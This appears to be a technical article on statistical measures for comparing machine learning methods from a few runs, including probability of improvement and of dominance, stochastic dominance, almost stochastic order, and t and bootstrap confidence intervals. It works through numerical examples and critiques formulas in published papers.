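A probability of 0.75, which Bouthillier and colleagues use as a threshold in a decision rule, corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations. In Li's comparison of 20 versions of DPO, single runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so an improvement would have to be about 2.2 points to reach 0.75. Many published gains are smaller than 0.95 standard deviations. Sahu and Pandey estimate that a third of single-run comparisons favour the worse method, which is equivalent to a probability of improvement of about 0.67.

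For methods A and B, the formula gives 0.74, close to the 0.76 from counting pairs. The agreement is partly luck, because A's score of 93 does not look like a draw from a normal distribution. If that run had scored 193, A's mean would have risen by 20 points, but its standard deviation would have risen from 11.5 to 55.5. The formula would then give 0.69, so a better result for A would make it seem less likely to win. Counting pairs would still give 0.76. The formula helps with interpreting a given probability and planning experiments, but there is little reason to use it instead of counting when actual runs are available.

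### Matching runs by their number

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* attributes the measure to Agarwal and colleagues but prints a different formula. It compares A's first run with B's first run, A's second with B's second, and so on, then averages the results over these N matches instead of over all pairs of runs.

This formula depends on the order of the runs, which is arbitrary because the runs are independent. If a researcher lists the runs of A and B from lowest to highest, as in the example, A wins all five matches and the estimate is 1.0 instead of 0.76. Of the 120 ways to match A's five runs with B's, A wins all five matches in 12 (an estimate of 1.0), four in 72 (0.8) and three in 36 (0.6).

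The average over all 120 matchings is 0.76. Matching runs in a random order is therefore right on average, but it adds noise without any benefit. For two identical methods with five runs each, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.22 with matching and 0.19 with all pairs. When the number of runs is large, matching needs about one and a half times as many runs to be as precise as using all pairs.

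Sorting the runs first causes a worse problem, because it makes the estimate wrong even on average. Suppose B's five scores are all more than 0.1 apart, and A's scores are B's plus 0.1. Each run of A would beat the run of B with the same rank, so matching the sorted lists would give 1.0. But A would win only 15 of the 25 possible pairs, or 0.6.

The sorted comparison shows that A's five scores stochastically dominate B's. One method stochastically dominates another when it is at least as likely to exceed any given score, and more likely to exceed some scores. The dominant method wins at least half of single-run comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, but dominance does not determine how many more it wins.

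The formula in *Simple Baselines* may be a slip that did not affect its results. The paper compares two scaffolds, which are programs that answer a question through a series of calls to a language model. ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate search system, designed one, and the other was the best of 50 that a language model wrote independently. The paper evaluated each scaffold ten times on maths exams and reports a probability of improvement of 0.49 for ShinkaEvolve's, so neither had a real advantage. Comparing only ten pairs of runs, with half-points for ties, can only give multiples of 0.05. Comparing all 100 pairs can give 0.49, so the paper probably did that.

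Matching runs makes sense when they share something that affects both scores. Bouthillier and colleagues study methods that learn from a fixed set of examples, such as labelled photographs. For each run, they randomly divide the examples into a training set and a test set. They use the same division for methods A and B and compare the two methods only within it. A division with unusually hard test examples lowers both scores, so it has little effect on which method wins. If the runs share nothing, Bouthillier and colleagues match them at random, although comparing all pairs would be more precise.

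Sharing a seed is a weaker reason to match runs, because even DER's own runs hardly agreed when they shared one.

Matching runs on a shared condition also changes what the probability refers to. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 points on average, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the two runs use unrelated divisions of the data, A wins 64% of the time. If they use the same division, and the division affects scores enough to give them a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.63 points and A wins 79% of the time, even though the methods and the average gain are the same.

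Psychologists have argued about the same choice. McGraw and Wong recommended using the smaller standard deviation for matched data, but Wuensch considers this a mistake because it makes the effect look larger. Someone who will train both methods on one dataset and keep the better one should use the 79%, while the 64% is the right figure for comparing a new run with a published score from another division. Anyone who reports only one of them should state which it is.

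### Averages over tasks and the Procgen results

On a benchmark with many tasks, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the probability of improvement separately for each task and average the results:

P(X > Y) = (1/M) × [P(X₁ > Y₁) + … + P(X_M > Y_M)],

where M is the number of tasks, and X₁ and Y₁ are the scores of methods X and Y on the first task. The average is the chance that X beats Y on a task picked at random. Researchers never compare a run on one game with a run on another, so they do not need a common scale for the games. Every task also has the same weight, so one game with huge scores cannot dominate the result as it can dominate a mean.

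An average probability of improvement of 0.75 can mean that X wins 75% of the time on every task, or that it always wins on three quarters of the tasks and always loses on the rest. In the second case, a user who knows which task they care about can be certain which method to choose.

An average near 0.5 is just as ambiguous. It can mean that two algorithms perform similarly, as Raffin explains in *Rliable: Better Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, an illustrated guide to the library. But it can also mean that each algorithm always wins on half of the tasks, in which case they don't perform similarly on any task. Papers should report the value for each task alongside the average.

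Agarwal and colleagues used the probability of improvement to check published claims about Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels that researchers use to test whether agents can cope with new situations. They had ten runs per game for each of six algorithms, and they calculated the probability for each pair in which a paper had claimed that one algorithm was better than the other. Many of the claimed improvements had a probability of only 50 to 70%. UCB-DrAC had been presented as better than PLR, but its probability of improvement over PLR was 40 to 50%, so if either algorithm was ahead, it was probably PLR.

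Agarwal and colleagues describe the other improvements as "only 50-70% likely". These percentages measure how often the new algorithm wins a comparison, not the chance that the claim of improvement is true. If the probability of improvement is 60%, the new algorithm wins six comparisons out of ten, and with enough data a researcher can be almost certain of this modest advantage.

The Procgen data cover 16 games, with ten runs of each algorithm per game. If two algorithms had identical score distributions on every game, the estimated probability of improvement would have a standard deviation of 0.13 for one game and 0.033 for the average over all 16. An average of 0.60 would therefore be strong evidence of a difference, because it is three standard deviations above 0.5, while an average of 0.53 would be weak evidence.

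The Procgen results therefore suggest that many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs, and that only some were doubtful. By the normal formula, a probability of improvement of 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.36 standard deviations, and 70% to a gap of 0.74. Someone who trains the new algorithm once could easily get a worse result than with the old one, even if the paper's claim is true.

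### Large gains, rare successes and circles

The probability of improvement does not depend on how much a method wins by. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a method that is 1% better on every task gets the same value as one that is 100% better. Both get 1.0 if no method's scores vary from run to run. A tiny gain with very consistent scores can therefore have a higher probability of improvement than a large gain with erratic scores. A comparison also needs to show the size of the gain in points.

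The probability of improvement can exceed 50% even for the method with the lower mean. *Simple Baselines* gives an example with two imaginary scaffolds. The steady one always answers 20% of the questions correctly. The erratic one answers 12% correctly in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the other. Its mean is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 100 = 20.8%, slightly higher than the steady scaffold's, yet the steady scaffold wins 90% of single-run comparisons. The formula for normal distributions would put the steady scaffold's chances at 49%, because it uses only the means and standard deviations.

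The paper uses this example to argue that researchers should compare whole distributions, not just means. The argument is strongest with few runs. In five runs, the erratic scaffold has a 59% chance of never getting a perfect score, which would make its mean 12%. One perfect score would raise its mean to 29.6%. A five-run experiment can therefore never show that the two true means are nearly equal. Counting pairs is much more stable here. In about 99% of such experiments, it would correctly show that the steady scaffold wins more often.

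But the erratic scaffold is the better choice for some uses. A company that runs a scaffold thousands of times and earns money for each correct answer should choose the erratic one, because its total earnings depend only on the mean score. Like DQN on Mountain Car, the erratic scaffold suits someone who can make several attempts and keep the best, since ten runs have a 65% chance of including a perfect score.

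Probability of improvement has another limit when there are more than two methods. Suppose that X, Y and Z each produce one of three equally likely scores.

| Method | Possible scores | Mean | Wins against the next method |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 5 of 9 pairs against Y |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 of 9 pairs against Z |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 5 of 9 pairs against X |

The probability of improvement can produce a cycle in which X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z, and Z usually beats X, so that no ranking of the three methods agrees with all the comparisons. Comparing means cannot produce a cycle, because single numbers can always be put in order. The probability of improvement cannot produce one on a single task either if all the scores are normally distributed, because the method with the higher mean is then always more likely to score higher.

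Averaging the probability of improvement over tasks can produce a cycle even when no method's scores vary from run to run. Suppose that on three games X always scores 3, 1 and 2, Y always scores 2, 3 and 1, and Z always scores 1, 2 and 3. X beats Y on two of the three games, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so the average probability of improvement is 0.67 in each case.

New methods are often tested only against the latest one. If a 2025 method has a probability of improvement of 0.6 over a 2024 method, and a 2026 method has 0.6 over the 2025 one, the newest method may still lose to the oldest more often than it wins. Researchers would have to compare those two directly to find out.

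### The chance that A has the higher average

A probability of improvement of 0.76 means that a randomly chosen run of A has a 76% chance of beating a randomly chosen run of the other method. It is not the probability that A is the better method. A thousand more runs would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay at about 0.76 if the first ten were typical.

The chance that A has the higher average, by contrast, depends on how many runs are averaged. The table gives this chance for averages of several new runs of each method, assuming that each method's scores follow a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of its first five runs.

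| New runs of each method | Chance that A's average is higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

Averaging cancels much of the luck in single runs, so as the number of runs grows, the chance that A's average beats B's approaches 100% if A's true mean is higher and 0% if it is lower. It stays at 50% only if the two true means are equal. Confidence about which true mean is higher also grows with more runs. A high figure may therefore reflect a large advantage or just a large number of runs.

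In 2018 the computer scientist Ben Recht proposed a chart based on the probability that a method's average score on a task is higher than that of the best method in the comparison. He calculated this probability with Welch's version of the t-test. For the original ten runs of A and B, Welch's test gives A a probability of about 0.89, while counting pairs gives 0.76.

Agarwal and colleagues object that Recht's method assumes normally distributed scores, that a single outlying run can affect it more, and that its rankings depend on which other methods are compared. They also object that it ignores the size of a gain, but so does the probability of improvement.

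The two kinds of probability rank the two imaginary scaffolds in opposite orders. With enough runs, a researcher would become certain that the erratic scaffold has the higher mean, even though the steady one would still win 90% of single-run comparisons. But it would take about 3,000 runs of the erratic scaffold for its average to have a 95% chance of being above 20%.

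## Probability of dominance: comparing one method with several at once

The probability of dominance is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of each of several others at once. Gideoni, Risi and Gal introduced it in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* to generalize the probability of improvement, which compares two methods, because they had to choose among dozens of candidate programs. Pairwise comparisons can form a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The probability of dominance gives each candidate one number, so it always produces a ranking.

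### Counting every combination of runs

Suppose there are M methods with N runs each. Taking one run from each method gives N^M possible combinations. A method's estimated probability of dominance is the fraction of these combinations in which its run has the highest score.

Suppose the earlier example includes a third method, C, which scores 61, 63, 67, 75 and 76. With five runs per method, there are 5³ = 125 ways to pick one run from each. A has the highest score in 65 of these combinations, C in 44 and B in 16, so their probabilities of dominance are 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13.

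The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of methods. Five methods with ten runs each have 100,000 combinations, and ten methods have ten billion. Gideoni and colleagues therefore suggest drawing one run at random from each method, noting the winner, and repeating. With 10,000 draws, the standard error from sampling is at most 0.005. More draws reduce this error, but not the uncertainty from having few runs.

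If no scores tie, sampling isn't needed at all. Take a run of A that scored a. It beats B in a certain share of B's runs and C in a certain share of C's runs. Every run of B appears with every run of C, so the share of combinations in which it beats both is the product of the two. Averaging these products over A's runs gives the exact answer:

P(A > B, C) = (1/N) × [F_B(a₁) × F_C(a₁) + … + F_B(a_N) × F_C(a_N)],

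where F_B(a) is the share of B's runs that score below a.

| Run of A | Share of B's runs below it | Share of C's runs below it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/25 |
| 70 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 12/25 |
| 71 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 12/25 |
| 74 | 5/5 | 3/5 | 15/25 |
| 93 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 25/25 |

The products add up to 65/25, and dividing by five, the number of runs, gives 65/125, or 0.52. For ten methods with ten runs each, this calculation needs only 90 shares per method instead of ten billion combinations. It also works when the methods have different numbers of runs.

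A's lead in the table depends heavily on one run, whose score of 93 accounts for 25 of A's 65 points. If that run had scored 73, A's probability of dominance would have been 0.44, barely above C's 0.43.

### Why multiplying the pairwise values fails

A's probability of improvement is 0.76 over B and 0.60 over C. Its probability of dominance over both is 0.52, not the 0.456 that multiplying the two would give.

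The same run of A is compared with both B and C. Multiplying the two probabilities would be correct if A made a separate run for each comparison. A run of A that scores 93 beats every run of B and C, while one that scores 62 loses to nearly all of them, so A's wins over B and over C tend to occur together. A beats C in 60% of all combinations, but in 68% (0.52/0.76) of those in which it beats B.

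The product of the pairwise values is never higher than the true probability, because a higher score for A can only raise its chances against each rival, so the two chances rise and fall together. The true probability also can't exceed A's lowest pairwise value, since beating both rivals includes beating the harder one. Here it must therefore lie between 0.456 and 0.60, and narrowing it further requires the scores from the individual runs.

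### Values that depend on who else is compared

If M methods are identical, each has a probability of dominance of 1/M. A value of 0.52 is therefore well above the 1/3 expected among three identical methods, and even 0.10 would be five times the 1/50 expected among 50. Gideoni and colleagues warn that adding methods generally lowers every value and that several of the top methods may end up with similar values. It makes little sense to compare values from papers that tested different sets of methods.

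Adding methods to a comparison can also change which one ranks first, even if the original methods' results stay the same. Of the two imaginary scaffolds described earlier, one always answers 20% of questions correctly, and the other is erratic, answering 12% in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the other. With only these two, the steady scaffold has a probability of dominance of 0.9. If we add nine near-copies of it, each with a score very close to 20%, the ten steady scaffolds split the same 90% of wins. Each then has a probability of dominance of about 0.09, and the erratic scaffold ranks first with 0.10.

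This is a problem when someone tests many small variants of one design alongside a single version of another. One remedy is to add up the variants' probabilities of dominance, which gives the probability that one of them wins. Another is to compare only one variant of each design.

Erratic methods also do better in a large field even without copies. To win, a run has to beat its rivals' highest score, which rises as more rivals join. A method that occasionally scores very high has a better chance of beating it than one that is reliably good. The probability of dominance therefore suits a contest in which each method runs once and only first place counts. It is less suitable for choosing a program that will run thousands of times, where the mean matters more.

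Ranking methods by probability of dominance also doesn't remove the circles. The three methods X, Y and Z beat one another in a circle, and their probabilities of dominance are 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27. Z ranks last, although it beats X in five of nine comparisons.

### Splitting the point when scores tie

The tie rule in *Simple Baselines* contains a mistake. *Simple Baselines* says that methods tied for first split the win evenly, but the formula, as printed in the latest version (October 2026), divides one point by the number of rivals that tie with the method. In a two-way tie, each method therefore gets a full point. In a three-way tie, each gets half a point, for a total of one and a half.

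An even split has to count the method itself:

points = 1 / (1 + number of rivals that tie with it for the highest score).

Two tied methods then get half a point each, three get a third each, and the total is always one. With only two methods, the corrected rule equals the probability of improvement but the printed formula does not, so the printed formula cannot be the generalization that Gideoni and colleagues describe.

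Suppose that three methods P, Q and R each sit a 30-question exam twice. There are eight combinations of their runs.

| Method | Correct answers | Points with an even split | Points by the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 12 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Q | 10, 11 | 1.5 | 2 |
| R | 9, 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | 8 | 11 |

The three probabilities add up to 11/8, or 1.375, under the printed formula. The error may not affect the paper's software, but anyone who programs the measure from the paper should correct it, since ties are common on short exams.

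Ties also complicate the product shortcut. Counting half of each rival's tied runs as beaten works for a two-way tie, but for a three-way tie it gives ½ × ½ = ¼ instead of ⅓. Breaking ties at random gives the exact answer. Each run draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the highest number wins a tie. If A's run draws u, it beats a tied rival with probability u, so the share of each rival's runs that it beats is (share below) + u × (share equal). The probability that A's run beats every rival is the product of these shares, averaged over all values of u. For P's run of 12, the product is 1 × (½ + u/2), which averages ¾.

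### Choosing a scaffold on one exam and testing it on another

Gideoni and colleagues needed such a measure because they were studying systems that design scaffolds, which are programs built from language-model calls. A design system writes many scaffolds, scores each on a set of questions and keeps the best. The researchers compared two elaborate systems that build on earlier attempts, ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, with random sampling, their name for picking the best of 50 independently written scaffolds.

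Each system selected a scaffold by its score on the 2024 AIME maths exam, and the researchers then tested that scaffold on the 2025 exam. Every scaffold used the small model GPT-4.1-nano and could call it up to ten times per question. For comparison, the researchers also tested majority voting, a hand-written scaffold that runs the model on the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

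The researchers first ran each scaffold three times on the 30-question exam. For all three design systems, accuracy was more than 10% lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, while for majority voting it was only about 5% lower. The automatically chosen scaffolds probably lost so much more because the systems had picked ones with lucky scores. When the researchers ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on the exams, accuracy on the 2024 exam was also lower than first reported. The 2025 exam is probably harder too, but that would lower every score, so it doesn't explain why the automatically chosen scaffolds lost so much more than majority voting.

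A rough calculation shows that luck could account for the extra loss. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy on AIME 2025 to 0.5% takes more than 60 sittings. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of sittings, so with three sittings it is about 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, the best of their scores would on average be 2.25 standard deviations too high, or about 5 points. That roughly matches the extra loss, if the reported percentages are points of accuracy. However, the noise estimate comes from a majority-voting scaffold, and other scaffolds' scores may vary more or less.

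Random sampling had seemed to do best of the three systems, but over the ten sittings its scaffold came out level with ShinkaEvolve's (the 0.49 mentioned earlier). That figure compares two finished scaffolds, so it doesn't establish that the two systems would find equally good scaffolds if they searched again.

Testing every candidate sixty times would cost over twenty times as much as testing each one three times, and one evaluation of a scaffold already costs between $1 and $10. The paper instead recommends re-testing in stages, which it calls an evaluation cascade. All candidates first get a cheap test, and only the promising ones get a longer one.

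Suppose 50 scaffolds are each run on the exam three times, and the best ten are then run ten more times. That takes 4,500 + 3,000 = 7,500 answers, compared with 15,000 for running all 50 ten times. Luck still affects the final choice, because even if the ten finalists were equally good, the top score would be about 1.9 points too high on average, but that is much less than 5. The final choice should use only the new runs, because luck in the first three helped select the finalists. Gideoni and colleagues do not prescribe a number of stages. They suggest at least 300 answered questions per candidate in the expensive stage, which is ten runs of AIME, and a stricter procedure when there are more candidates.

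When random sampling used a cascade and the probability of dominance, it picked a better scaffold, whose accuracy held up on the 2025 exam. That scaffold did about as well as majority voting over ten answers (its probability of improvement was 0.495), so the search had still not beaten a scaffold that takes only a few lines of code.

This result is good evidence for re-testing but very little evidence for the probability of dominance, because the researchers introduced both at once. To test the measure alone, they could compare this result with a run of the same cascade that keeps the scaffold with the highest mean. The two rules would probably pick the same scaffold in most cases. If all the scaffolds' scores have about the same spread and shape, the one with the highest mean also has the highest probability of dominance. The measure could make a real difference only when some scaffolds'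 scores vary more than others', and then it might pick a more erratic scaffold.

### Stochastic dominance and its relaxations

Stochastic dominance, despite the similar name, is a relation that either holds or does not. One method dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each score level and more likely to reach at least one. Doerr (2018), in *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics*, notes that some fields leave out the last condition, so two identical methods dominate each other.

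Doerr explains the relation with three games of chance.

| Game | Possible winnings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| First | 500 or 1,500, equally likely | 1,000 |
| Second | 500 (chance 1/3), 800 (1/6) or 1,500 (1/2) | 1,050 |
| Third | 2,000,000 (1/1000), otherwise nothing | 2,000 |

The second game dominates the first because it has the same chance of paying 1,500 and a better chance of paying at least 800. Nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose the first. Neither the second game nor the third dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on the player's attitude to risk. Doerr proves that, in general, one distribution dominates another exactly when its average value is at least as high under every way of valuing scores that never gives a lower score more value than a higher one.

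Yet, with ties counted as half a win, the second game beats the first in only 54% of single plays, and it beats the third in 99.9% without dominating it. When all three games are compared at once, their probabilities of dominance are about 0.46, 0.54 and 0.001, although the third has by far the highest mean.

In practice, stochastic dominance rarely shows which of two methods is better. In *Deep Dominance*, Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019) examined 510 comparisons between neural networks that label the words in a text. The networks' scores varied with their settings as well as their seeds. A test for stochastic dominance identified a better network in only five comparisons (0.98%). Requiring a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation identified one in about half.

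One set of scores does not dominate another if it is behind at even one rank. Ranked from lowest to highest, A's scores in the example are 62, 70, 71, 74 and 93, and C's are 61, 63, 67, 75 and 76. A is ahead at every rank except the fourth, where it is one point behind. So A's five scores do not dominate C's, though they do dominate B's.

Dror and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker relation, almost stochastic order, which tolerates small violations. They took it from *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order* (2017). With equal numbers of runs, the calculation is simple. Subtract C's scores from A's at each rank, square the differences, and find what share of the total comes from ranks where A is behind:

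ε = (sum of squares where A is behind) / (sum of all squares).

The differences between A and C are 1, 7, 4, −1 and 17, and their squares add up to 356. Only the −1 violates A's dominance, and its square is 1, so ε = 1/356, or about 0.003. ε is 0 when A dominates C and 1 when C dominates A.

A loses 40% of single-run comparisons with C, even though an ε of 0.003 looks like overwhelming superiority. Dror and colleagues want a comparison to come with a score that reflects how likely the better model is to produce a better output. In this example ε does not do that, because it measures the size of the gaps rather than how often A wins. Squaring also gives extra weight to the largest gap, and A's run of 93 accounts for 289 of the 356.

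Because ε comes from a limited number of runs, their test adds a safety margin to it. At the usual 5% level, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, with the standard error estimated by the bootstrap. They call A better than C if the sum, written ε_min, is below 0.5.

In all 510 comparisons, one method won under this test, but the test can also end without a winner. The values of ε for the two directions add up to 1, but ε_min adds a margin to each, so the two values of ε_min add up to more than 1. Both can exceed 0.5, and then neither method wins, which is sensible when the data are too few to decide. Dror and colleagues argue that there must nearly always be a winner because the two values of ε_min add up to 1, but this contradicts their own formula.

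In *deep-significance*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) provide software for the test and check it on simulated scores. When both sets of scores came from the same distribution, the test raised no more false alarms than standard tests, and fewer as the samples grew. But it missed real differences more often. They found that a threshold of 0.2 for ε_min gave an acceptable balance between the two errors.

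*Kompetencer* (2022), which trained models to classify the skills mentioned in job advertisements, used the looser threshold of 0.5. It compared all pairs of models on five seeds each and corrected for the number of comparisons. The safety margin therefore depends on redrawing only five scores per model, which is little data for estimating uncertainty.

Another relaxation ignores the size of the gaps. *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (Arza, Ceberio and colleagues, 2022) defines the dominance rate, which is 1 if A stochastically dominates its rival, 0 if the rival dominates A, and somewhere between if neither does. To estimate it, we count, for each run, how many runs of each method scored at least as high. The method with the higher count is ahead at that score. With n runs of each method and no ties, the estimate starts at 0.5, adds 1/(2n) for each of A's runs where A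 is ahead, and subtracts 1/(2n) for each of the rival's runs where the rival is ahead.

A is ahead of C at four of A's runs (62, 70, 71 and 93). They are level at 74, because two runs of each method scored at least 74. C is ahead at only one of C's runs, 75, so the dominance rate is 0.5 + 4/10 − 1/10 = 0.8.

| Measure | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement | 0.76 | 0.60 |
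| Dominance rate | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Violation ε (0 means that A dominates) | 0 | 0.003 |

Arza and colleagues themselves point out a weakness of the dominance rate. Suppose one method's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and another's between 0 and 0.9, so the first method dominates. Now suppose the second method scores between 1 and 1.5 in one run out of ten and behaves as before in the rest. It then dominates the first, so the first method's dominance rate falls from 1 to 0. The first method's probability of improvement falls only from 0.55 to 0.495, which better reflects how little has changed.

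Arza and colleagues prove that no measure can both identify stochastic dominance exactly and change by no more than the share of runs that changed. The dominance rate has the first property and the probability of improvement has the second. With few runs, the second property seems more valuable, because you can't tell from five runs how a method behaves in its rarest 10% of outcomes.

Arza and colleagues also show that the Mann–Whitney test, which researchers have used to detect stochastic dominance, does not detect it. The test uses the same count of pairs as the probability of improvement. They drew 400 scores from each of two distributions. Scores from one were usually slightly better, and scores from the other were far better in 7.5% of cases. Neither distribution dominates the other, but the test gave a p-value below 0.005 in all 10,000 repetitions. A small p-value is evidence that one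 method wins more often, though the other method may still have the best scores.

Arza and colleagues ran two optimization programs 1,000 times each on a problem where an earlier study, with 20 runs, had found them equal. The chance of winning and the dominance rate were both close to 0.5. But one program's best 30% of runs were better than the other's, and its worst 2% were worse, so it is the better choice for someone who can run it repeatedly and keep the best result. They recommend at least 100 runs for this kind of analysis, far more than most deep learning experiments have, though they admit that the number is arbitrary.

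### How often each method ranks first

A rank distribution also compares several methods at once and is easy to confuse with the probability of dominance. It shows how often each method comes first, second and so on when researchers repeatedly resample the runs and rank the methods by overall score, as Agarwal and colleagues did for the DeepMind Control Suite.

For the example, ranking the methods by their mean over five redrawn runs gives quite different numbers from comparing single runs.

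| Method | Probability of dominance | Share of redrawn experiments in which it ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | about 84% |
| B | 0.13 | about 2% |
| C | 0.35 | about 14% |

As with two methods, more runs make the ranking of averages more certain but don't change how often A wins when one run of each method is compared. If each method had 20 runs with the same spread of scores, A's share of first places would rise to about 98%, but its probability of dominance would stay at 0.52. Someone who wants to know whether A really has the highest mean needs the rank distribution or a confidence interval for the difference in means.

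With five runs, the 84% figure is unreliable. About a third of the redrawn experiments leave out A's run of 93, and in those A comes first only about 56% of the time.

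## Confidence intervals from three to ten runs

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. With three to ten runs, the actual percentage depends on how the researcher calculates the interval and how the method's scores are distributed. It can be close to 95%, but one common calculation gives 75% with three runs, and the percentage can be below 50% for a method that occasionally fails badly. An interval also has to be narrow enough to be useful, since one that includes nearly every possible score will almost always contain the true value.

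### The Student t interval

The interval of 59.7 to 88.3 for method A's mean is a Student t interval. It extends on either side of the mean by the standard error (5.1) times a multiplier of 2.776 for five runs.

If the researcher knew the method's true standard deviation, the multiplier would be 1.96. An estimate from a few runs can be much too small, because the runs may happen to lie close together. If scores follow a bell curve, three runs give a standard deviation less than half the true one in 22% of experiments. With ten runs, this happens in about 1%. The t multiplier is larger than 1.96 to allow for such cases.

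| Runs | Multiplier for 95% | Distance from the mean to each end, in standard deviations of a single run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.706 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 4.303 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.776 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.262 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.093 | 0.47 |

With three runs, an interval calculated using 1.96 has a coverage of 81%. Some papers plot error bars of one standard error either side of the mean, which have a coverage of only 58% with three runs and 66% with ten.

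The t interval has the right coverage for bell-shaped scores even with two runs. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, simulated 10,000 samples each of two, three and four values from a bell curve, and the interval contained the true mean in 94.9%, 95.0% and 95.2% of them, respectively. But the intervals are very wide. Two runs that scored 70 and 74 give an interval from 46.6 to 97.4.

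### How wide the intervals are in practice

CRAX is a benchmark of simulated robots that must complete tasks without breaking safety limits. It runs fast enough that its developers, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), could train eight algorithms 20 times on each of eight tasks. They used these runs to calculate the half-width of the 95% confidence interval (the distance from the mean to either end) as a percentage of the mean. Averaged over tasks, it was about 90% with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five.

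The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so going from three seeds to five would by itself reduce the half-width only from 40% to 31%. The t multiplier also falls, from 4.303 to 2.776. Together, the two effects would reduce the half-width to about 20%, close to what the experiment found.

Tomilin and colleagues describe the gains from using more than five seeds as small, but they used ten for their main results. Five seeds are too few for many comparisons. If two methods have similar means and each has a half-width of 22%, their means must differ by about 26% before a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Individual tasks also differ widely from the average. With ten seeds, the half-width was around 5% on the two easiest tasks and around 30% on the three hardest, where training sometimes fails to produce a useful agent.

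On two of the tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the interval from 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. The same could have happened with method A. If its first three runs had scored 70, 71 and 74, the t interval would have been 66.5 to 76.8. Adding the runs of 62 and 93 would then have widened it to 59.7 to 88.3. A narrow interval from three runs may therefore reflect a consistent method or a coincidence, and it is impossible to tell which from the three scores alone.

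### An interval for the difference between two methods

The interval of about −6 to 22 for the difference between A's and B's means uses Welch's version of the t formula, which starts by combining the two standard errors:

standard error of the difference = √(s_A²/5 + s_B²/5) = √(26.5 + 4.2) = 5.5,

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' runs.

The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, a count of how much information the data contain about the standard deviations. For the mean of a single method, it is the number of runs minus one. For Welch's interval with five runs of each method, it is

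(26.5 + 4.2)² / (26.5²/4 + 4.2²/4) ≈ 5.2.

Two methods with equal standard deviations would have eight degrees of freedom. This comparison has 5.2, closer to the four that A alone would have, because A's scores vary so much more than B's that most of the uncertainty comes from A's five runs. The multiplier is then 2.54, which gives an interval of 7.8 ± 14.1.

A very good run can make this interval less favourable to A. If the run that scored 93 had scored 75, A's lead would have been 4.2 points and the interval about −3 to 11. The higher score raises the estimated lead, but it raises the standard deviation even more, so the lower end of the interval falls to −6.

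Overlapping intervals, including t intervals from five runs, do not rule out a difference. If a method D scored exactly 7 points more than B in every run, its interval would be 67.5 to 78.9. That overlaps B's interval of 60.5 to 71.9 by more than 4 points, but the interval for the difference would be 0.3 to 13.7, which excludes zero.

The separate intervals overlap unless the means differ by more than 11.4 points, but a difference of 6.7 points is enough for the interval for the difference to exclude zero. This threshold is lower because bad luck for one method rarely coincides with equally good luck for the other, and because the calculation estimates the spread from ten runs instead of five. If two t intervals do not overlap, Welch's interval for the difference also excludes zero.

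### The percentile bootstrap

The percentile bootstrap repeatedly redraws from the observed scores instead of using the formula. For method A, the computer draws five scores at random from 62, 70, 71, 74 and 93, putting each one back before the next draw. It might draw 70, 93, 62, 70 and 74, which have a mean of 73.8. The computer repeats this thousands of times and sorts the means. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of these means to the 97.5th.

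Five scores can be redrawn in only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely ways, so we can calculate A's interval exactly. It runs from 66.2 to 84.2, a width of 18.0 points. The t interval from the same five scores is 28.6 points wide, although both intervals aim for 95% coverage.

The bootstrap interval is narrower for two reasons. Redrawn means vary slightly less than the means of real new experiments would, with a standard deviation of 4.6 instead of 5.1. The percentile method also doesn't account for the uncertainty in the standard deviation, so its interval extends about two standard deviations of the redrawn means to each side, while the t interval extends 2.776 standard errors. For bell-shaped scores, a 95% percentile interval contains the true mean roughly 85% of the time with five runs and 90% with ten.

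For the difference between A and B, the bootstrap repeatedly resamples five runs of each method separately and subtracts the means. The resulting interval is about −1 to 18, compared with −6 to 22 from Welch's formula. Much of the narrowing comes from ignoring the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only five runs, and it makes A's advantage look almost established.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found a similar shortfall in real data. With ten test cases, the t interval for a program's mean accuracy at outlining structures in medical images had 92.5% coverage, while bootstrap intervals had 88 to 89%. Owen describes a more lopsided result from a 2023 study by L'Ecuyer and colleagues. They tested intervals on 2,400 numerical integration problems and counted a method as failing on a problem if its coverage was clearly below 94%. The percentile bootstrap failed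 on 1,698 problems and the t interval on three. The errors in these problems are nearly symmetric, which suits the t interval especially well.

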